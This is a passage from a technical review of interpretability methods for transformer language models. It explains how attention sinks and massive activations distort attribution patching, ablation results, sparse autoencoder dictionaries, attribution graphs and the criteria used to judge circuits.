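Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, while removing a sink is a large change. Suppose that a head can attend to 100 tokens and gives one of them a weight of $a = 0.999$. This takes a score lead of about 11.5 over the other 99. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = a(1-a) \approx 0.001 .$$

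If we extrapolate this gradient linearly, removing the whole lead should lower the weight by $11.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0115$. The weight actually falls by 0.989, to 0.01, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 86.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's values on two prompts. In Pythia-12B, the method gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects. Many of them caused large changes in attention, which suggests that saturation caused the low ranks. The proposed fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and uses the gradient only from that point on. In the example, this gives the full drop of 0.989. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

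Kramár and colleagues found another source of error. If a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in either can make an important component look irrelevant. Erasure by later heads could cause this cancellation. They address the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

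The fix for queries and keys is exact only up to the attention weights, and everything after them is still a linear estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation and $M(a)$ the output measure as a function of that activation, then

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) \approx \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

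where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first serves as a warning score. In the softmax example, this ratio is about 5.7, far above the 0.3 that the researchers use as a cutoff in Pythia-410M. But a single correction raises the estimated drop only from 0.0115 to 0.077. Dividing the change into five equal steps and applying the correction at each gives 1.01, close to the true 0.989.

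Real models show a similar pattern. The table gives the average error on the five most important attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
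| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the change was too large for a single correction, which overshot. On factual questions, errors stayed large even with five steps.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the nonlinearity next to the patched component, and that local fixes such as the one by Kramár and colleagues are therefore incomplete. Their main evidence concerns the activation functions of neurons. They tested whole heads instead of separate queries and keys, so they did not test the case where softmax saturation matters most. The five-step version also takes more compute, with ten backward passes per component and prompt compared with one forward pass for exact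 patching. For a short list of doubtful components, exact patching seems the better choice.

A gradient can vanish even when the softmax is not saturated. If $o$ is the head's weighted sum of values, its derivative with respect to the score of token $j$ is $a_j(v_j - o)$. This is near zero when token $j$ has almost all the weight, because $o$ is then close to $v_j$. It is also near zero when several tokens share the weight and have the same value, as two no-op sinks would. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses the term "attention self-repair" for the way gradients vanish through softmax redistribution. Its method, GIM, changes the softmax gradient to compensate and improves the search for circuits. But in Zhang and Wang's tests on single components, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

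GIM also treats the divisor in normalization as fixed, a common choice in attribution patching. This makes the estimates more stable, but it hides any effect that passes through the divisor, including most of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2.

### Ablation at sink positions

All three kinds of ablation remove information about the current input, but only zeroing also removes what is constant across inputs. Nearly everything at a sink is constant, so the choice of ablation can reverse the result, as it did when Sun and colleagues ablated the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B.

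In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) show the same reversal for register tokens. They replaced the registers after every block and tested what the final vectors could still be used for. The table gives their results for the small DINOv3 model.

| Registers replaced with | Classifying images | Labelling image regions |
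|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged) | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Their averages | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The other replacements suggest that the model needs only something register-like in those positions, whereas zeroing alone would suggest that it needs information held in the registers. The class token is a useful control. Replacing it with its average reduced classification to chance, so this method can detect information about the image when a task depends on it.

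In DINOv3, however, the averages and swaps left the patch vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 to the originals, so they could do little harm on tasks that use the patches. The DINOv2 results are stronger evidence, because performance held even though the similarity fell to about 0.95. But these results are hard to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' report that averaging two registers in a small DINOv2 model roughly halves the similarity of the patches. The studies may have computed their averages differently.

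The choice of replacement value also affects which components end up in a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needs more components to keep its performance when everything outside it is set to zero than when everything outside it is set to averages. The additional components may well include housekeeping components, because averages supply their constant contribution even when they are left out of the circuit.

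An average must also match the sink's position. If a channel holds 2,557 at one token out of 2,048 and values near zero elsewhere, its average over all positions is about 1.2, so using that average at the sink is practically the same as zeroing it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each position. This solves the problem for the first token but not for the first full stop, which is a sink in LLaMA2-7B and occurs at a different position in each text. Swapping activations between texts has the same problem, and so does padding a shorter text on the left, which can move its sink out of line with the other text's. To preserve a sink's constant, the analyst has to take the replacement values from other sinks of the same kind.

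### Patching between prompts with the same first token

Patching misses whatever two prompts have in common, and a shared first token is an extreme case. Because that token attends only to itself, every activation at its position is identical in both runs, and patching one into the other changes nothing. Attribution patching also gives exactly zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations, which is zero. Both methods give this result however much the model depends on the sink. All the individual prompt pairs that Kramár and colleagues list begin with the same token, BOS.

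The usual check on a finished circuit has the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts and checking that the behaviour persists. If all the prompts start with the same token, the sink stays intact, so a circuit can pass this test while depending on a sink that it omits.

Changing the first token helps less than expected, because almost any token develops massive activations in first position in a Llama or Qwen model. But patching can still show what controls whether a head uses the sink. If a head attends to BOS on one prompt and to a name on the other, its queries differ, and patching the query will move the attention.

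Blocking sinks one at a time can also miss their role, because the attention may move to another sink. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, restoring one of them in a run where both are broken brings the behaviour back.

### Checks an analyst can run

Before interpreting any result, it helps to record which tokens have unusually long vectors and which receive the most attention in each layer. The two lists can differ, and both can change between prose and code. The following checks then cover most of the problems above.

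- **Attention maps.** Set the sink's value to zero while keeping the attention weights. In a separate run, block attention to the sink and let softmax redistribute it. If only blocking does harm, the sink carries no needed content but keeps other content out.
- **Similarity and spectra.** Recompute them without the sink tokens, and then without the few largest channels. A conclusion that depends on either is mostly about housekeeping.
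- **Gradients.** Patch the top-ranked components exactly. Then patch random groups of the rest and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that do not. Kramár and colleagues use this comparison to put an upper limit on any effect that the ranking missed.
- **Ablations.** Use zeros, matched averages and matched values from other inputs, and compare the damage.

| Zeros | Average | Other inputs | Likely explanation |
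|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No harm | No harm | The network needs a constant |
| Harm | Harm | Harm | The part carries information about this input |
| Harm | Harm | No harm | The network needs a typical value, and the average is not typical |
| No harm | No harm | No harm | The part is idle, or another part compensates |

The third pattern can occur when a part's vectors are long but point in different directions on different inputs, because their average is then much shorter than any of them. None of these replacements can detect a sink that works by tagging tokens.

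## What sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs leave out

Much recent interpretability work studies dictionary features, the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, instead of a network's own heads and neurons. Because massive activations affect which directions an autoencoder learns, many researchers remove these activations from its training data.

### Training on squared error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it from a few learned directions $d_j$:

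$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0 .$$

Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ over millions of tokens while keeping most of the weights $z_j$ at zero. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights for each token. A transcoder works the same way, except that it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input.

Squared error gives long vectors far more influence than short ones. Suppose that in a text of 1,024 tokens, the BOS vector has length 600 and each of the others has length 1. The squared length of the BOS vector is 360,000, while those of the others add up to 1,023. An error of 6% of the BOS vector's length adds 1,296 to the loss, which is more than reconstructing every other vector as zero would add.

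Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in ten models. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component. The autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the main direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w} .$$

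In Qwen-2.5-7B this ratio is about 890. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

Representing the main direction also uses up features. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a weight of 10, add up to (12, 0), which a single feature along (1, 0) could represent with a weight of 12. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor the single feature when there is room for both. Removing the first of the pair leaves (6, −8), which has an error of 8 along the second axis, where the value should be 0.

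Delisle and Tan found many such partial features, and which ones formed depended on the random seed. In five models, they ranked features by how much zeroing each one raised the loss. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. A researcher who used this ranking to select features in these models would mostly get arbitrary pieces of the main direction. In GPT-2, penalizing large weights raised the share of the top 50 that recurred across seeds from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

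### How public dictionaries treat the first token

The main public releases avoid much of this problem by leaving tokens out or rescaling them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models and excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, excluded the beginning and end tokens from training for Llama 3.1 8B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also excludes BOS when training on up to 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B.

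Gemma Scope and Llama Scope also rescale their inputs, but by one factor for all tokens. A BOS vector 600 times as long as the others would still be 600 times as long, so only excluding it from training removes its influence. *ScopeSAE* (2026) normalizes each token separately and divides its error by its squared length. This keeps long vectors in the training data without giving them extra weight, but the original scale has to be stored outside the dictionary.

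Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of the two errors for several releases.

| Release | Treatment of long vectors | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Leaves out special tokens | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders | Normalizes each token | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Leaves out special tokens | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Leaves out special tokens | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | Leaves out extremely long vectors | about 1.03 |
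| Qwen Scope, tested on all tokens | | 98.8 |

The ratio of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 implies that one direction still accounts for about half the variance after the special tokens are removed. Dropping the first position lowers the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so other tokens there must have massive activations too.

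The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries were not trained on the BOS position, where most of the massive activations in the Gemma and Llama models occur. A dictionary can reconstruct activations very poorly at tokens it was not trained on. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Scope autoencoder's error outside the main direction was 178 times the variance there, far worse than always predicting the average.

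### Frozen coefficients in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph for a prompt has nodes for the active features, the input tokens and the predicted outputs. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

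To make these effects linear, the method holds the attention weights and the normalization divisors at the values they had on the prompt. For a path through one attention head, from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$, the edge is roughly

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,\frac{a_{ij}}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_i}\,\big(d_s W_V W_O\big)\cdot e_t .$$

Here $z_s$ is the source feature's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $e_t$ is the direction the target responds to. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ and the divisors $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_i$ are fixed numbers.

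Sinks and large activations act mainly through these fixed numbers. If a sink takes 95% of a head's attention, every edge from another token through that head shrinks to a twentieth. The graph shows the weak edges but has no node for whatever made the head attend to the sink. An outlier dimension that doubles $\sigma_i$ halves every edge that passes through that divisor. A feature that acts like an entropy neuron, by changing only the final divisor, would have almost no edge to the output. If the dictionary covers its position, a broadcast sink is easier to detect because its value vector contributes directly to other tokens.

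Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that holding attention patterns fixed makes some graphs "essentially useless". For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word.

Error nodes do not fill this gap. An error node holds the difference between a feed-forward block's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. Adding these differences back lets the graph reproduce the model's output exactly on the prompt being studied. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so they show that something is missing without showing what caused it. They also cover only feed-forward outputs, so a graph with no reconstruction error could still leave every attention pattern unexplained.

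The public version of the method, a library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*, sets even the error nodes at the first position to zero. Anthropic states that its Gemma graphs use transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. According to the library's change log, Decode Research's *Releases*, attribution ignores the first token "to avoid position-0 artifacts". For Gemma 3 chat models, the library zeroes the error nodes at the first four tokens, which are the same in every prompt and which the transcoders never saw in training. If BOS broadcasts a substantial vector, the graph will omit that contribution, and a feature's incoming edges will no longer add up to its full input.

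### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is a product of two residual vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Write the vector at the attending position as $x_i = \sum_m z_m d_m + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error, and the vector at the attended position in the same way. With $W = W_QW_K^\top$, and leaving out constant scaling,

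$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top = \sum_{m,n} z_m z_n\, d_m W d_n^\top + (\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon) .$$

For the head that attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", the large terms pair features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the "Sally" side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

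The researchers also measured how much each attention head contributes to each edge. To do this, they used autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, because with transcoders the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. With autoencoders, however, they could no longer treat feed-forward blocks as linear.

The formula applies to the first token as to any other, but none of the paper's case studies examines a sink. The bias terms could in principle reveal one. On a multiple-choice question, the researchers found heads whose query bias always favours correct answers, while other terms strengthen this preference when an answer is due. A sink's score could similarly split into a constant term and terms from features that switch the head on or off. But if the autoencoder was not trained on BOS, most of the sink's side of the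 product would probably fall into the error term.

A larger problem is that a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "Sally" and the sink are the only tokens, with scores of 5 and 3. "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the sink's score rises to 8, "Sally" gets 5%, although every term in its own score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the competition between them. They can list the terms at every position, but finding the important inhibitory ones still takes manual inspection. For heads with a sink, decomposing the difference between a token's score and the sink's might help.

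Interventions on single heads can also miss the mechanism, because other heads may compensate. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers had to edit 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many edits. Public tools are beginning to include attention, and Neuronpedia (2026) has launched graphs that trace it using methods from the OpenMOSS group.

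### Features that are active on most tokens

Some dictionary features are active on a large share of tokens, even though the method is designed to find sparse ones. These dense features seem to come from the model's activations rather than from autoencoder training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) removed the directions that dense features span and trained new autoencoders on what was left. Few new dense features appeared, but if density were a side effect of training, it should have returned.

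Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense because a feature's weight cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and Stolfo link dense features to several roles, including tracking position, regulating entropy and reconstructing a principal component. These roles resemble housekeeping, but other dense features carry content, such as the part of speech or the first letter of the next word, so density is a poor guide to whether a feature does housekeeping. The retraining test shows only that the directions are present in the activations, not that the model depends on them.

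Attention sinks do not yet have reliable features of their own. The closest candidates are what Delisle and Tan call canonical features, which align closely with the main direction and recur in every training run. Of their ten dictionaries, four had one such feature, Gemma 2 2B's had two, and five had none. In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 features were active almost exclusively at BOS, but only 3% of them recurred with another seed. Initializing one GPT-2 feature along the main direction reduced the typical number of partial features from 65 to one, but raised the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 14.9% to 16.5%.

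Delisle and Tan's preferred remedy, bypass, subtracts the main direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, bypass raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It preserves the massive activation as a separate number but does not explain how the network uses it.

The features that control attention to a sink may be easier to find than a feature for the sink itself. Delisle and Tan predicted the next layer's attention from ordinary tokens to the first token, averaged over heads. After they removed the main direction, a linear predictor still explained over 70% of the variation in seven of eight models. The main direction alone explained at most 13%. Dictionaries trained without BOS could therefore contain much of the information that determines how strongly a token attends to the sink, although a correlation does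 not identify which features control that attention.

### The case for exclusion

The best argument for leaving out BOS is that its vector at each layer is the same in every text, so excluding it loses no information about the input. The argument is weaker for a full stop that becomes an attention sink, because its vector can depend on the text before it.

Two of Delisle and Tan's experiments help weigh the benefit against the drawback. In the first, they trained autoencoders with and without vectors more than ten times the median length, and compared the errors on ordinary tokens. In the second, they replaced each token's value along the main direction with the average at that position and measured the model's loss.

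| Model | Unexplained, trained on all tokens | Unexplained, long vectors left out | Original loss | Loss with position averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 3.15 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 2.58 | 4.44 |

The unexplained shares exclude the main direction. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the main direction with a constant for each position barely changes the loss (Llama's stayed at 2.60), which supports excluding it. But leaving out the long vectors barely improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in these three models, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it made the reconstruction worse. Position averages also failed in Qwen-2.5-7B, probably because its massive activations occur at different positions in different texts.

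Defenders of exclusion want features that people can understand more than they want better reconstruction. The closest evidence comes from bypass. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. A score of 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.73, while random features scored about the same as before. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for the most important features fell from 0.84 to 0.74, possibly because the original set included features that were active only at BOS, which are easy to describe.

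Researchers could test exclusion directly by training dictionaries with and without sink tokens and scoring both the same way, with equal numbers of active features. To measure what is lost by excluding sinks, they could fix the sinks' vectors at stored constants and check whether attribution graphs still predict the effects of interventions. The prompts should include some on which heads switch between active and dormant, since a sink with a constant vector can still have a varying effect when the queries change.

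## Is an explanation incomplete if it leaves housekeeping out?

Many explanations of a model's answers assume its attention sinks without explaining them. Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, and most public dictionaries exclude the first token. Whether such an explanation is incomplete depends on what it has to include, and the best-known criteria for that come from a study of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names.

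### Three criteria for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right ending is "Mary". GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that "name mover" heads give to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. A few heads work against the name movers, and backup heads take over if the name movers fail.

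To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each token position and each sentence template. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the circuit's. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of its own parts, $K$, also replaced by averages. They proposed three criteria:

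- Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small.
- Completeness requires $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- Minimality requires that for every part $v$ of the circuit, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would favour the less complete circuit. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over, and a circuit without backup heads cannot reproduce that.

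Even the larger circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. A search for the worst choice of $K$ found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

### Why the criteria overlook a constant part

Wang and colleagues did not intervene on embeddings, normalization or feed-forward blocks in these tests. In GPT-2, the first positional embedding and the first feed-forward block play a large part in forming the attention sink, so the sink stayed intact throughout. They did find that knocking out all the feed-forward blocks after the first leaves the model unable to do the task. Their circuit therefore explains what the heads do while the rest of the network works normally.

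Extending the tests to every component would not solve the problem. Suppose that a part $s$ has the same activation in every sentence of the task and of the reference set that supplies the averages. Replacing $s$ with its average then changes nothing, so for every $K$,

$$F\big((C\cup\{s\})\setminus K\big) = F(C\setminus K).$$

Adding $s$ to the circuit cannot improve faithfulness or completeness, and its minimality score is always zero. The minimality criterion therefore requires researchers to leave out a constant part, however badly the network would fail without it.

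The first token fits this description exactly in any template that opens with a fixed word such as "When". Zeroing activations would give the sink a large minimality score, but Wang and colleagues avoided this because later parts of the model may rely on an average activation as an implicit bias.

The choice of reference set determines which parts appear to matter. Every sentence in the name task contains a repeated name. If the researchers had averaged over those sentences, the averages would have preserved the repetition, and the heads that detect it might have seemed unnecessary. They avoided this by using sentences with three different names. However, both sets of sentences contain a normal sink, so comparing them cannot show what the sink does. Showing that would require a reference set in which the sink is missing or in a different place.

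### A sink as the threshold in a bracket counter

In one published circuit, the algorithm cannot be stated without the sink. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with everything else fixed at its average over the training data.

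One task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The model does this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. Head 125 in layer 2 gives every token about the same attention, so its output is the average of the bracket signal over the text. This average serves as a measure of depth.
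3. Head 80 in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. Its output is large only if the depth is high enough to overcome a strong attention sink, and a large output makes the model close two brackets.

The sink here is a learned number $b$ in the denominator of softmax, as in GPT-OSS, and not a token. To see how it sets a threshold, simplify head 80 so that all $n$ tokens have the same key $k$ and the same value $v$, with the depth $q$ as a single number. The output is then

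$$v\cdot\frac{n\,e^{qk}}{e^{b}+n\,e^{qk}} = v\,\sigma(qk+\log n-b).$$

With 100 tokens and $b=10$, the head outputs 8% of $v$ when the score $qk$ is 3 and 93% when it is 8. Without the term $e^b$, the weights on the tokens would sum to one and the head would output $v$ at any depth, so its output would be the same for both lists.

A model could count brackets without a sink, for example by using a neuron as the threshold. But this model's algorithm compares $b$ with another quantity. The number $b$ meets the constancy condition for housekeeping, and it acts on routing. Yet the no-op it makes possible is also how the model represents the answer "flat".

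Gao and colleagues confirmed two errors that the explanation predicts. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list raise the average and make the model close two brackets. A very long nested list dilutes the average, so the model closes only one bracket. In the simplified head, doubling the text to 200 tokens without adding brackets halves the score from 8 to 4 and reduces the output from 93% to 33% of $v$. The long-list attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability.

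The search for small circuits can switch off only neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream, so the learned sink stays in every circuit, whether or not the task needs it. The sink is not counted in the reported size of seven nodes and four edges. The researchers describe it in their text, but a reader who had only the list of nodes and edges would miss the threshold.

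### Are weight-sparse circuits faithful?

This case matters less if the circuit misrepresents the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires that any two activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable, and that the model perform equally well when parts outside the circuit take values from other inputs. The circuits meet the first requirement only on some tasks. For the second, Gao and colleagues used averages instead, and early experiments showed that the requirement was much harder to meet with values from other inputs. They argue that averages are more likely to make a good circuit look bad than a bad one look good, and they confirmed that deleting the circuit's parts from the full model severely impairs performance on the task.

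They also edited the bracket circuit by hand, leaving out a later attention layer that amplifies the depth signal and scaling up the original signal to compensate. To justify the change, they tested the full model on its training data. Zeroing the amplified signal raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a multiple of the original raised it by 0.0007. The amplification therefore mostly rescales the signal, though the replacement still caused about a sixth of the loss increase that zeroing did.

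A circuit can also be accurate on its task but misleading about what its parts do elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed single feed-forward weights and had a language model write a short rule for where each one matters. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. This is a clear advantage for sparse models, but most of their nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description.

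The 15% figure may undercount housekeeping. A rule passed only if it applied to at most half of all positions, so a weight that matters almost everywhere would count as uninterpretable even if its function were simple.

The dilution attack is good evidence that the explanation of the bracket counter is faithful, because the attack worked on the full model and the errors tracked the size of the depth signal. However, it tests the averaging more directly than the threshold. Changing $b$ in the full model would test the threshold better, by showing whether the list length at which the model starts to fail moves as the formula predicts.

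### Control signals in the name-choosing task

The sink is easier to overlook in the name task because none of the named steps refers to it. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced communication between heads on this task but excluded every case in which a head attended to the first token. They reasoned that heads attend there when a token needs no meaningful change.

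Their next method made the sink part of the analysis. As Franco and Crovella explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they start with the score that a head gives to token $j$ from position $i$ and subtract the average score of the other $m$ tokens:

$$c_{ij} = s_{ij}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\neq j}s_{ik}.$$

This quantity is positive whenever token $j$ gets more than an equal share of the attention. It is also linear in the scores, so Franco and Crovella (2025) can divide it among earlier parts of the network. They split the head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the attending token and one for the attended token, and look for the fewest directions and earlier parts that account for the attention. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* reports that the method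 also reveals coordination across many heads.

On the name task, the method found "control signals" that produce attention sinks. In GPT-2, these signals are in the vector of the attended token. This fits the circuit Ran-Milo and colleagues described, in which the first position's key matches a constant query bias. In Gemma 2 2B, the signals are in the vector of the attending token. A signal there can change from word to word even when the sink token stays the same, as happens with the GPT-2 neurons that raise a head's attention to BOS.

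Whether the name task's explanation needs these signals depends on what it is meant to explain. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a score of 5, "John" 3 and the sink 4, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the sink's score rises to 8, the weights on "Mary" and "John" fall to 0.047 and 0.006. "Mary" still has 7.4 times the weight of "John", so the head still favours the right name. But the difference between the two weights is 14 times smaller, and the head's direct effect on the logit difference shrinks accordingly. An explanation of which name wins can leave out the sink's score as long as this head's preference decides the answer, but an explanation of why the logit difference is 3.56 has to include it.

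The linear measure detects this kind of competition poorly. In a sentence of 20 tokens, raising the sink's score by 4 lowers the measure for "Mary" by only 4/19, or about 0.2, even if the sink then takes most of the attention. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the actual softmax weight, which reflects the full effect of raising a competitor's score. The average graph for the name task shrank from 205 nodes to 85 in GPT-2 and from 688 to 87 in Gemma 2 2B.

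They also found that GPT-2 uses two circuits, depending on whether the right answer is the first or second name. When it is the second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover attends to that mark. When it is the first, the same name mover relies on different signals. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the wording of the sentence. So even an explanation of content needs to specify which sentences it covers.

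For some heads, attending to a sink is part of the rule they implement. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes a GPT-2 head that attends from a word to others of the same kind, such as from "red" to "blue" and "green", but never to copies of the word itself. If the text contains no other word of that kind, the head attends to BOS. An explanation of what the head does in any sentence has to include this fallback, although an explanation limited to sentences with several colours can omit it.

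### A failure on repeated words

Language models asked to repeat one word many times often break off and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the circuit that identifies the first token and turns it into an attention sink.

In Llama-style models, this circuit relies on the first token's attention output not being mixed with other tokens' values. Suppose that a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word, and that a head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly. At the last copy, the ordinary tokens get a share of

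$$\frac{20}{20+n},$$

which is 50% after 20 copies and 2% after 1,000. The rest of the attention goes to copies with identical value vectors, so the layer's output approaches what the word would produce if it stood first. Later blocks then treat the copies as first tokens and give them massive activations too. The extreme case is Gu and colleagues' text of a single repeated token, which left Llama and Mistral models without a first-token sink.

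Yona and colleagues found that some sequences without simple repetition disrupt the circuit similarly. They also designed a targeted edit that restored the model's ability to repeat a word without reducing overall performance. The edit is the best evidence for their explanation because it changed only how the network handles sinks.

An account of repetition that describes only the heads that copy earlier tokens could be accurate for ten copies, but it would incorrectly predict that the model succeeds with a thousand. The attention sink, which is constant across ordinary texts, changes when the input contains a thousand copies.

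### The argument for omission

We usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and a condition present in both cases does not account for the difference. For example, people usually say a match lit because somebody struck it. Oxygen was also necessary, but it was there before the match lit. By this standard, an explanation of why GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John" can leave out a first token that is the same either way.

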